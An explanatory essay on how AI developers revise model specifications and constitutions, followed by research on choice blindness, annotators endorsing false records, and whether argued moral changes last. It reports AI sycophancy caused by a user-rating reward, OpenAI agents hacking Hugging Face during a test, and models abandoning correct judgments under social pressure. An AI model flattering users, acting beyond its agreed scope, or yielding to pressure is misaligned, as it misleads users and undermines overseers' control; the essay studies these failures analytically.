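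OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward model gives a candid reply 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while the ratings give them 0 and 1.5. If w is the weight on the ratings, the candid reply scores 2 and the flattering one scores 1 + 1.5w. The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds two thirds, even though nobody has changed the specification.

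Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its other tests and a trial with users looked good, and none of the tests that decided a release specifically measured sycophancy. Afterwards OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let behavioral problems block a launch. These changes fit the diagnosis, because a second rule against flattery would have affected the reward no more than the first did.

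OpenAI has also clarified its Model Spec. In its March 2026 account, it notes that the rules "Do not lie" and "Be warm" may conflict. The assistant should be polite but should not tell white lies that flatter users against their interests. The October 2026 version adds the case of a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat and now asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should not slant its answer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi, a blogger who compared the two versions, objects that stating one's party isn't a request for biased coverage, and worries about what a model might infer from needing the warning.

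These revisions have not eliminated flattery. On the day OpenAI published the October 2026 text, more than 20 months after the February 2025 version, it also updated GPT-6 for some ChatGPT users to reduce overly flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Scrutiny of alignment grew after the attack, and OpenAI then revised its model guidelines in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

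The attack is hard to blame on a missing principle. Since September 2025, the Model Spec had included instructions for agents to stay within a scope of action agreed with the user, prefer reversible actions and cause as little disruption as possible. The release notes for August 18, 2026, a month after the attack, list no change to the rules for agents.

The October version includes changes that fit the incident. Thezvi reports that models must now treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. This removes a possible excuse for ignoring the earlier rules. Models also may not delegate actions they are forbidden to take, and a new section requires them to support human oversight, correction and shutdown.

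At the same time, OpenAI moved the general principle on controlling side effects from the top level of authority to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. Thezvi asked Claude Opus about the change and was told that it made no practical difference given what users could already do, but still regretted it. Thezvi also found it odd that the principle mentions only side effects, since an agent's intended effects can be just as real. An agent that treats breaking into a company as its task might not classify the damage as a side effect.

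OpenAI didn't mention the attack in its release note for the revision. The timing and wording make a connection plausible, but OpenAI was also preparing for more capable agents, which would have given it reason to write much the same rules.

### Anthropic's two constitutions

The principles Anthropic published in 2023 were mostly short instructions for choosing between two responses. The company drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules written by DeepMind, and added some principles of its own.

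Anthropic reported that training had sometimes made the model judgmental or annoying, so it added principles to the constitution that favored proportionate responses. One of them favored responses that showed ethical awareness without a condescending or condemnatory tone. Anthropic kept the original principles and used the new ones to counterbalance them.

This kind of counterweight affects only some comparisons when a model draws one principle at random for each. If 3 of 60 principles warn against preaching, on average only one comparison in 20 uses one of them, though the model may still learn a reasonable balance over many comparisons.

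Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is a long essay that explains the company's reasons. Anthropic prefers judgment to strict rules in most situations, but the document sets an order of priority for conflicts and includes seven absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create biological weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic expects parts of the document to look mistaken in retrospect and intends to revise it.

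The document also describes a kind of failure that the five diagnoses above would miss. Suppose a developer trains a model always to recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. The rule is clear, and the advice is often good. But if the model follows the rule even when doing so doesn't help the user, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user, and carry that attitude into other conversations. Anthropic presents this as a risk, not a measured effect. If Anthropic is right, developers can't judge a rule just by checking the cases it covers.

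### Searching for failures before release

Researchers can look for weak spots in a constitution before users find them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) began with a list of more than 3,000 values in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They had a language model write over 300,000 requests in which two legitimate values conflict, including versions where the user leans toward one of them. They collected responses from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

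For each request, a language model rated how strongly each response favored each value, from 0 to 6. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores. In the address case, if six models' responses scored 6 for privacy and the other six scored 1, the standard deviation would be 2.5. If half scored 6 and half scored 5, it would be 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found more than 70,000 requests on which the models diverged significantly.

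Models from different companies can disagree because the companies want different things, even if no specification has a gap. The researchers therefore also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Cases in which all five broke the specification were 5 to 13 times as common when the models disagreed strongly as when they disagreed little. The models that judged compliance also disagreed with one another fairly often, which suggests that parts of the specification could be read in several ways.

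The method is better at finding ambiguity and conflict than wrong rules. If a specification clearly required assistants to give out addresses and every model followed the rule, there would be no disagreement to flag it. To catch such rules, people would still have to read some of the cases on which all the models agree.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts two legal remedies for ambiguous rules. Legislators and agencies can rewrite an unclear rule, so the researchers automatically revise rules until a panel of language models disagrees less about which responses comply. Courts can follow established principles of interpretation when they apply a rule, so the researchers also try giving the panel instructions on how to interpret it. In tests on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations,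 both methods made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent.

Entropy is a natural way to measure this kind of disagreement. If a share p of the panel thinks a response complies, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose ten readers apply "never withhold relevant information" to the caller's request. If five think that refusing breaks the rule, the entropy is 1. If only one thinks so after the rule is rewritten, the entropy drops to 0.47. Either "never withhold an address" or its opposite, "never give out an address", would bring it to 0. A program that rewrites rules only to increase agreement could produce either one, so someone has to check that the clearer rule is also what the people who wrote the original wanted.

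### Rewriting a constitution automatically

IterAlign, which Chen, Wen and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes further and writes new principles from a model's failures. It repeats four steps:

1. The model responds to prompts designed to provoke harmful behavior.
2. A stronger language model identifies the bad responses and writes principles that address what went wrong.
3. The original model uses these principles to revise its bad responses.
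4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the revised responses, and the next round looks for the failures that remain.

If the model gave out the address, the stronger model might propose the principle "protect people from those who may want to harm them". The original model would then rewrite its answer as a refusal and train on the new answer. Chen and colleagues report that the method improved harmlessness by up to 13.5 percent and also improved truthfulness, helpfulness and honesty on several tests.

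In effect, IterAlign treats every failure as a sign that a principle is missing. If the constitution already forbids giving out the address, the second step may only restate that rule in new words. The extra training may still help, but we can't credit the new principle without comparing the result to a model trained on equally good corrections made without it. The prompts also bias the method, because prompts that provoke harmful answers won't reveal needless refusals, such as refusing to tell a tenant about asbestos. Adding harmless requests that the model tends to refuse would help correct this.

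Later work has paid more attention to which principles belong in a constitution. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) selected principles from an existing constitution by mapping how the principles relate to one another, and used them to improve a model's safety while preserving its general reasoning. They also found that positively worded principles about behavior matched human preferences better than negatively worded ones. The trained models, however, followed the negative principles well and struggled with the positive ones, so the wording people prefer may be harder to train.

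### Exceptions or new principles?

After a failure, a developer can add an exception for that kind of case or restate the principle behind it. In the address case, the developer could add the exception for people at risk, or restate the principle as, for example, "give people what they need to decide for themselves, with regard for everyone the answer affects".

The exception is easier to check than the broader principle. OpenAI wants rules specific enough that one reader can write a response to a realistic prompt and another can see that it clearly follows or breaks them. The exception also changes little else in the assistant's behavior, whereas the broader principle might make the assistant hesitate to tell a tenant about the asbestos because the answer also affects the landlord.

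OpenAI argues that even sufficiently intelligent models need more guidance than "be helpful and safe". Intelligence doesn't determine how to trade off values on which people disagree, and with so little text the model would make those decisions itself. Written rules also force a company to make its changes explicit. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution combined with case law, in which rulings on particular cases settle questions the general principles left open.

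But exceptions accumulate, and each can conflict with the others. Doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of possible conflicts, from 190 pairs for 20 rules to 780 pairs for 40. Exceptions also help only with failures that someone has already seen. The exception about risk covers the ex-partner's address, but a model might not apply it to her work schedule, which could lead the caller to her just as easily. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi doubts that a purely rule-based approach can survive large advances in capability, and lists conflicts between rules of equal authority among the approach's problems.

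Restated principles have a different weakness. Almost everyone can agree with principles like honesty and care, and the difficulty starts when the two conflict. thezvi complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's October 2026 text have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. But OpenAI says it aims to use examples close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

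A developer can combine the two approaches by adding exceptions first and restating the principle once several of them share a reason. For example, exceptions for addresses, work schedules and a friend's medical history all protect people who aren't in the conversation. Before adopting a general principle of protecting such people, the developer should test it on every case the exceptions had settled and on cases that already came out right, such as the tenant's. If the principle conflicts with any of those verdicts, the developer has to amend it or give up the verdicts.

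### Did the new wording change the model?

Adding a sentence to a specification doesn't automatically affect the model. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, and describes the behavior it wants without saying how it trains models to follow each part. Some methods, such as deliberative alignment, use the text more directly by training a model to recall written rules and reason about them before it answers. OpenAI says this helps but doesn't completely solve the problem of models behaving differently in new situations.

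A model's behavior sometimes changes before its written constitution does. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognize and support people in distress more reliably, and on October 27 it expanded the Model Spec's guidance on mental health. Someone comparing the September and November models might have credited the new text with an improvement that came before it. The two changes may have had a common cause, such as the advice OpenAI was getting from mental health experts.

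OpenAI has also published Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that tests as many of the text's requirements as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI concludes that its models have become better aligned over time, but acknowledges a small distortion from testing older models against newer policies. An invented example shows how this works. Of 100 scenarios, 90 test rules that haven't changed and 10 test new ones:

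| | Unchanged rules (90) | New rules (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80 | 2 | 82 |
| Newer model | 82 | 8 | 90 |

The total rises by 8 points, but 6 of them come from rules that didn't exist when OpenAI trained the older model, so the increase exaggerates how much better the newer model follows instructions. Those 6 points are still the most useful result for judging whether the new rules had an effect, because compliance rose far more on the new rules than on the old ones.

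Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the newer model probably differs in many other ways. A developer could train two copies of the same model, changing only the clause, and repeat the training a few times to see how much results vary by chance. People who don't know which copy wrote each response should then judge the responses to requests kept out of training. If the clause forbids giving out an ex-partner's address, the test should include callers who ask for her work schedule, to see whether the model has learned more than the example. It should also include the patient and the tenant, in case the model has learned to withhold information from everyone.

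## Does endorsing a revised view show that it is one's own?

A company that revises its constitution can ask people whether they agree with the new wording, and elicitation procedures often end with a similar question. A researcher adds an exception to a respondent's principle and asks whether that is what she meant, or a chatbot writes a values card and asks whether it represents her. Saying yes declares the view to be her own, but that alone doesn't show that it is, because people also endorse the opposite of what they said a few minutes earlier and give good reasons for it.

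Choice blindness is the failure to notice when one is asked to explain an answer one did not give. Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with pairs of photographs. Participants picked the face they found more attractive, and the experimenters sometimes showed them the other one and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of these swaps at the time.

### The self-transforming survey

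Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral views. They approached 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Of these people, 81 rated abstract principles, for example that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The other 79 rated statements about issues in the news, such as whether the government should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

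The questionnaire was on a clipboard, with a slip of paper glued lightly over part of the first page. When participants folded that page back to fill in the second, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back of the clipboard and stayed there. When they returned to the first page, their ratings were next to reversed statements. Someone who had given an 8 to forbidding surveillance now seemed to have given an 8 to permitting it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

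| Statements | Reversals noticed at once | Reversals people said afterwards had felt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Concrete issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

(The paper's text gives 8 percent instead of 10.6.) In all, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Hall and colleagues counted detections generously, because after showing people the trick they asked again whether they had suspected anything.

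Many participants also defended the reversed view. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and judged how strongly each speaker agreed with the statement. All three agreed that 53 percent of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The raters' estimates matched the false ratings about as closely as the genuine ones, so a researcher could not have spotted the false answers by looking for half-hearted arguments.

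Some accepted reversals may not be contradictions, though. One statement called it deplorable to shelter immigrants whom the government had ordered to leave, and the reversed version called it commendable. Someone who thinks sheltering them is acceptable but not admirable can consistently disagree with both.

Strong convictions helped people notice reversals only slightly. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general noticed no more reversals than anyone else. People who rated a particular statement more extremely were more likely to notice its reversal, but they still missed 31 percent of reversals when they had chosen a 1 or a 9. Politically active people noticed reversed issues more often than reversed principles. After accounting for this, Hall and colleagues found no difference in immediate detection between principles and issues.

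This evidence does not show that a new view cannot be someone's own. A respondent confronted with a conflict between her principle and her case judgment sees both answers and knows that she is changing one, whereas the people in the park did not know that anything had changed. But if a researcher misreports her principle and she accepts the misreported version, her endorsement and reasons can look just like those of someone who has thought the matter through.

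### Do people keep the false answer?

Hall and colleagues told participants about the trick straight away, so the researchers could not test whether the new views lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. In two experiments, 140 and 232 participants rated political statements by marking a line from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The software then moved two of each participant's answers to the other side of the midpoint, and the participant reviewed four answers, including those two, with an experimenter. Half of the participants only had to confirm each answer, while the other half also had to explain it. All of them could change an answer by pressing a button.

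Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about six or seven days. The table shows how far their ratings had moved toward the false answer. The first two rows combine both experiments.

| Answers | Shift after minutes | Shift after about a week |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, accepted and only confirmed | 20 points | 10 points |
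| Altered, accepted and explained | 30 points | 20 points |
| All altered answers compared with untouched ones, experiment 1 | 13 points | 5 points |
| All altered answers compared with untouched ones, experiment 2 | 12 points | 7 points |

The last two rows better measure the false record's effect. The software chose at random which answers to alter, but participants chose which alterations to accept, and they more often accepted changes to answers they had been less sure about. Less certain people might have drifted further anyway. The lower figures in these two rows include alterations that participants corrected, so they understate the effect on people who were fooled. Even so, 5 to 7 points is a notable effect a week after a single glance at a false answer.

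The same problem affects the finding that explaining a false answer strengthens it. The difference was clear in both experiments among the alterations people accepted. Across all altered answers, it was only about 3 points and not statistically significant, partly because people who had to give reasons also corrected somewhat more of the alterations. Asking for reasons may therefore help some people notice an error while making others more committed to it.

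The later ratings may also reflect what people remember saying rather than a change in what they value. *Self-delivered misinformation* combined a choice blindness experiment with a memory test. People who had missed a reversal of their answer later reported a different answer from their original one 70 percent of the time, nearly always in the direction of the false version. The rate was 19 percent for statements that had not been altered. Strandberg and colleagues think their participants behaved fairly sensibly, since a record of one's answers is normally good evidence of what one thinks.

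It is less clear whether a false answer affects other decisions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a policy survey before a Swedish election so that the total favored the coalition they opposed. Participants corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they discussed, and 92 percent of participants accepted a total that contradicted their original position. Their voting intentions moved an average of 16 points out of 100 toward the other coalition, compared with 2 points in a control group. Ten percent switched coalitions. The researchers say that 48 percent were open to switching, but this includes people who were undecided throughout.

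Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues did not find this effect in Argentina (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). People online missed 55 percent of altered answers, but only 5 percent then changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 percent of a control group. The online alterations were mild, moving each answer just past the midpoint. But the researchers also reversed answers in face-to-face interviews with 56 people, and none changed their vote. Some said the questions had missed what mattered to them politically. A respondent might likewise accept a false principle about disclosure and still refuse to give the caller the address.

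### Annotators who explain choices they did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness in the kind of comparison used to train AI. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and picked the better one. For four of the pairs, Wu then asked them to justify their choice on a page that showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, or 9 percent.

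The justifications are more varied than this figure suggests:

| What the participant wrote | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Wrote something too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

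Participants clearly defended the wrong response in only about a fifth of the cases. More often, their reasons fit their real choice. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* similarly reports that when people missed a swap, 62 percent of their responses were consistent with their original preference and 20 percent implied a significant change. People can therefore fail to object to a false record without adopting it.

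Wu's paper is a single-author preprint with a small sample. The 200 swaps came from 50 people, and 11 of those people made all 18 detections, so the margin of error is wider than if 200 different people had each seen one swap. Participants could object only in a text box meant for reasons, which probably lowered the detection rate. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models classified the justifications, although Wu reports checking all of their initial classifications by hand.

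The larger problem is Wu's claim that people who fail to object produce a corrupted training signal, because the swap took place after they had chosen. Suppose the respondent picks the reply that refuses to give out the address, and the next page shows her the reply that discloses it. She may praise that reply for being clear and direct, but an ordinary training pipeline would already have stored her preference for the refusal, and that label is correct. Asking for her reasons fails as a check on the label. That failure matters for methods that train on written reasons or let people confirm a summary of their views, and much less for methods that only record choices.

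Wu also tested what happens to a reward model when the labels really are wrong, by swapping the two responses in some pairs from a public dataset. In the smaller of two models, the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16 percent of the labels were wrong. In the larger one, it halved at 33 percent. Accuracy at picking the preferred response hardly changed at first. In the smaller model, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of the labels wrong. Wu sees this as a failure that standard tests miss.

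However, much of it follows from the arithmetic of random errors. Suppose annotators prefer the refusal 80 percent of the time, and random errors reverse 20 percent of the labels. The refusal then wins 68 percent of the recorded comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model fits these records with a score gap of ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, compared with ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 without errors. The gap is nearly halved, which is appropriate for less reliable data, but the refusal still scores higher, as it would with any error rate below one half.

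Errors are more dangerous when they cluster in particular places. Wu found that swapping the labels of the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30 percent with the largest gaps did much less damage. People are most likely to accept false records of close decisions, so a procedure that lets a mistaken read-back overwrite the original label could introduce errors in close cases, where they do more damage.

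### Would an AI judge notice?

Wu also asked fifteen language models to choose between two responses and then told them, in a friendly tone, that they had picked the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent. This test was easier than the one people took, because each model could still read its first answer in the conversation.

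In another version, the first answer contained a choice but no reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim 52 percent of the time, up from 1.5 percent. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, though the abstract presents DeepSeek-R1's jump as the general result. Six models detected nearly every false claim whether or not their first answers included reasons.

The models did much worse under pressure. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, the typical model changed its answer 91 percent of the time. All fifteen models predate today's leading ones, so the exact rates may no longer apply. But the test shows a weakness in treating a model's agreement as confirmation, since a model that can recall its choice accurately may still abandon it to defer to the person asking.

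### Trust, hidden awareness and weak attitudes

One objection to these experiments is that participants trusted the form. People sometimes tick the wrong box, and few expect a researcher to forge their answers. Among the Swedish voters, those who corrected an answer said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one suspected manipulation. Trust is a good explanation of why people accept false records, but it makes endorsement less informative, because a respondent who says yes may mean only that she trusts the researcher to have recorded her view correctly. Trust alone also doesn't explain why the false answer still affected people's ratings a week later, unless they had come to believe it.

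Another objection is that people notice more than they admit. Rieznik and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer they reviewed. Among 816 people who had objected to neither of two altered answers, 60 percent were less confident in both of those answers than in either of the two untouched ones. If the alterations had made no difference, about one in six would have shown this pattern. Wu also cites pupil measurements by Grassi and colleagues that suggest people detect alterations without reporting them.

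Researchers could use this hidden awareness by asking people to rate their confidence when reading their answers back to them. But average confidence was only 6 points lower for altered answers that people accepted (74 out of 100) than for untouched answers at a similar point on the scale (80). That difference can show that a batch of records contains errors, but it is too small to identify which of one person's answers is false.

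People may accept reversals partly because they had no real opinion to begin with. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people corrected 58 percent of altered political answers. Only the extremity of the original answer predicted correction, not how central the issue was to them or how committed they felt. But the opinions were not random. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, only 12 to 17 percent of untouched answers had crossed the midpoint after a week, compared with 41 to 47 percent of altered answers that people had accepted.

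Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *How to change the opinion on opinion change*, a page about the Swedish group's research, instead cites the lasting effect of altered answers as evidence that the original attitudes weren't shallow. This doesn't follow, because an altered answer might last because the original attitude was weak. The stability of the unaltered answers is better evidence. In any case, developers can't just exclude people with weak attitudes, because few people have firm views on the new and difficult cases where developers most need guidance.

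### Views written with an AI assistant

An AI system can also influence what people endorse without misreporting anything. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. This slant affected both what they wrote and how they answered a survey afterwards.

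Nobody deceived these writers about their earlier answers, and they were free to ignore the suggestions. A respondent who develops a principle with a chatbot's help is in a similar position. If the chatbot keeps suggesting words about openness, she may sincerely endorse a stronger principle of disclosure than she would have written alone.

An assistant's suggestion can contain a good argument, and people who change their minds because of a good argument have reason to call the revised view their own. But if an assistant with the opposite opinion would have moved them just as far the other way, their endorsement reflects the assistant's opinion as much as their own. Researchers can measure this influence by randomly giving half of the respondents an assistant that leans toward disclosure and the other half one that leans toward privacy. If 70 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the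 second endorse disclosure by default, the difference of 25 percentage points comes from which assistant they were given.

### How to make a read-back more reliable

A read-back is the step in which a researcher or program shows people a record of their views and asks whether it is right. To see how little a yes may reveal, suppose that 20 percent of the records misstate the person's view. In the Argentine experiment, people accepted about 93 percent of their true answers and 55 percent of the altered ones. At those rates, the probability that an endorsed record is accurate is

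(0.80 · 0.93) / (0.80 · 0.93 + 0.20 · 0.55) = 0.87.

The endorsement has raised it from 80 to only 87 percent.

The simplest improvement is to show the respondent's original words next to the revised version and mark what the researcher or chatbot added. Wu's participants saw only one response when they gave their reasons, so they had nothing to compare it with. Showing the case again may not be enough. In *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?*, people reread descriptions of behavior they had judged and saw the opposite of their own answer. Delaying the reversed answer until they had finished rereading did not make them more likely to reject it.

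It would be better for the respondent to restate her view unaided before she sees anyone else's version. She could write down when an assistant should withhold information, and then judge a new case, such as one in which a caller asks for his ex-partner's work schedule. If the researcher's draft principle would have the assistant disclose the schedule and she thinks it should not, the draft is probably wrong, even if she later approves of its wording. The researcher should ask for her reasons only after she has checked the record of her view, because defending a mistaken record may make her more attached to it.

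Researchers can also plant errors to find out how carefully people check. Suppose respondents object to a share d of planted errors and to a share f of records known to be accurate, such as exact copies of their own answers. If they object to a share o of the real drafts, the share that is actually wrong is roughly

e = (o − f) / (d − f).

With the Argentine rates (d = 0.45 and f = 0.07), objections to 15 percent of the drafts would imply that about 21 percent are wrong. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones. A complete reversal is too easy to notice if the usual mistake is to drop a condition or a word like "never". For values cards, a researcher could give some participants a stranger's card. If most of them also said that it represented them well, the high approval of merged cards would be weak evidence that those cards represent people's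 values.

Planted errors can do harm because people may come to believe them. Researchers should reveal and correct them before the session ends, and keep the affected answers out of the training data. They could also warn people at the start that some records contain deliberate mistakes. This would make the deception milder and give respondents a reason to read carefully, but they would probably catch more errors than people who weren't warned.

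Finally, the researcher can ask for confirmation again after a week, without showing the earlier record. The influence of a false record or a leading chatbot then has time to fade, though the Swedish experiments show that a week is not enough for it to disappear. Some answers change on their own, so the researcher should also ask again about unrevised views for comparison.

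## Do changes of moral view produced by argument last and affect behavior?

A respondent who is convinced by an argument to add an exception to her principle may drop the exception within a month, or may go on acting as she did before. Milton Rokeach, a social psychologist at Michigan State University, began studying this in the 1960s by confronting students with their own values.

Students ranked 18 values, including freedom and equality, by their importance to them as guiding principles. Rokeach then showed them that students like them typically ranked freedom far above equality, and suggested that such students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that people who sympathized with civil-rights demonstrators ranked equality higher than people who didn't. A student who supported the demonstrators but had ranked equality near the bottom could see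 the conflict for herself. A control group ranked the values without seeing these findings or Rokeach's interpretation.

Rokeach described the results in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973). The confronted students moved equality up their lists and still ranked it higher more than a year later. Some months after the session, the NAACP, a civil-rights organization, sent students in both groups a letter inviting them to join. The letter didn't mention the experiment, and more of the confronted students responded than students in the other group.

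That is a large effect for one session, but Rokeach did more than point out a conflict. His comment about other people's freedom discouraged students from resolving the conflict by caring less about the demonstrators. He also told students what their peers thought, which can change minds without any inconsistency. Comparison with a control group that hears nothing can't separate these influences. McLellan's *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* used a better design for this, randomly assigning 300 students to four versions of the treatment or to a control.

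Rokeach's work involves three outcomes that don't always occur together. People may keep stating the new view, change related judgments to match it, or act differently. In *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Hollen studied whether changing a value also changes attitudes toward the things that serve it. For example, a student who comes to care more about equality has reason to support a housing law only if she thinks the law promotes equality. If her opinion of the law stays the same, her new value may be shallow, or she may doubt that the law works.

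### Receipts after a class on eating meat

Eating meat is easier to measure than most moral behavior because a university can count the meals that contain meat. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,143 students in philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an optional film. The others had a similar lesson on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the meat lesson to reduce meat purchases. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, having previously found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors.

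*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021) reports a repeat of the study with 730 students. This time, all the students had the lesson on meat, half of the classes watched the film, and not all the teaching assistants were vegetarians. The researchers obtained campus receipts for 495 students in the first study and 113 in the second.

| | First study, after charity lesson | First study, after meat lesson | Second study, before lesson | Second study, after lesson |
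|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 29% | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| Agreed that they should feel guilty if they ate it | 25% | 37% | 32% | 42% |
| Planned to avoid it | 37% | 42% | 27% | 34% |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat | 52% | 45% | 51% | 42% |

In the first study, 52 percent of each group's purchases were meat at the start. In the second, the share among 226 students outside the courses barely changed, from 52 to 53 percent. The question about plans to avoid meat was worded differently in the two studies, but in both, students' moral judgments changed more than their plans.

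The lesson led hardly any students to become vegetarian. The researchers examined every purchase by 38 students in the first study who bought little meat after the lesson, and found that only one had clearly switched to vegetarian food. The average fell because many students bought somewhat less meat.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues found no sign that the effect faded. In the first study, meat made up 47 percent of the larger purchases in the first two weeks after the lesson and 45 percent over the whole period afterwards, so they estimate that the effect lasted at least several weeks. They had hoped to follow students for a year or more in the second study, but the pandemic prevented it.

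### Did students buy less meat because they had changed their minds?

Students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was wrong bought only slightly less meat. In the first study, the correlation between this opinion and the share of purchases with meat was −0.13. We can use this correlation to estimate how much of the change in behavior came from the change in opinion.

The lesson raised agreement by 0.35 standard deviations. If the correlation reflects the effect of opinion on purchases, this lowers the meat share by 0.35 × 0.13 standard deviations. A percentage can't have a standard deviation above 50 points, so the fall is at most

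0.35 × 0.13 × 50 ≈ 2.3 percentage points.

The actual fall, compared with the charity group, was 6.6 points, so the change in opinion would explain about a third of it at most. The true share could be higher if the question measured students' opinions poorly, but the lesson probably also worked in other ways. It may have made meat less appetizing, or led students who already disapproved of eating meat to act on that view.

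The film in the second study also suggests that opinions and purchases can change independently. Students' opinions ended up about the same whether or not they watched it. But among larger purchases, the meat share fell from 51 to 37 percent in the classes that watched the film and from 50 to 47 percent in the others. This comparison is tentative because only 87 students in the two groups made such purchases both before and after the lesson. Across all purchases, the difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance.

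Other people also influence whether someone commits to acting on a moral view. At the end of class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5 percent in one class to 79 percent in another. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. When researchers ask for a commitment in a group, the responses may reflect the group's influence as much as each person's own view.

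The charity lesson shows that an argument can also have the opposite effect. Students who had read that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of saving lives were *less* likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid expensive luxuries. They may have resented the argument. They may also have started to count restaurant meals as luxuries, as in the article, and realized how much they would have to give up. In that case, their answers changed partly because they understood the question differently.

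The studies have some weaknesses. In the first one, the assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who taught the meat lesson were vegetarians. Assistants also differed in how persuasive they were, with agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranging from 27 percent among one assistant's students to 59 percent among another's. The main analysis treats purchases as independent, although many came from the same student. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for differences between students, but they did not do the same for assistants. The second study eases the concern about vegetarian assistants, because opinions also changed among students whose assistants had said they were not vegetarian.

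### Three years of meals

The longest record of purchases comes from *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023). The study followed 213 students at Occidental College in Los Angeles, of whom 145 bought meals on campus in all three years. About half heard a talk on meat, with roughly 25 minutes on climate change and 20 on health, which ended by urging them to eat less meat. They also received a list of plant-based meals in the dining halls. The share of their meals containing meat fell by 5.6 percentage points relative to the control group over the three years, with no sign of reversal.

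Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe the first year of this experiment less favorably. They report that meat purchases in the group that heard the talk fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then slowly returned to about their earlier level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, a briefing on the first-year results, reports that the effect was strongest in the first semester but remained statistically significant over the full year.

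Differences in method could explain some of this. Jalil and colleagues compare each student with their own earlier purchases, whereas a group percentage also depends on how many meals each student buys. Suppose two students each buy 100 meals before the talk, one with meat 40 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, for an average of 60 percent. Afterwards, both cut their rate by 5 percentage points, but the lighter meat eater now buys only 60 meals on campus while the other still buys 100. Together they buy 96 meals with meat out of 160, which is still 60 percent, so the group appears to have relapsed even though both students have kept to their lower rates.

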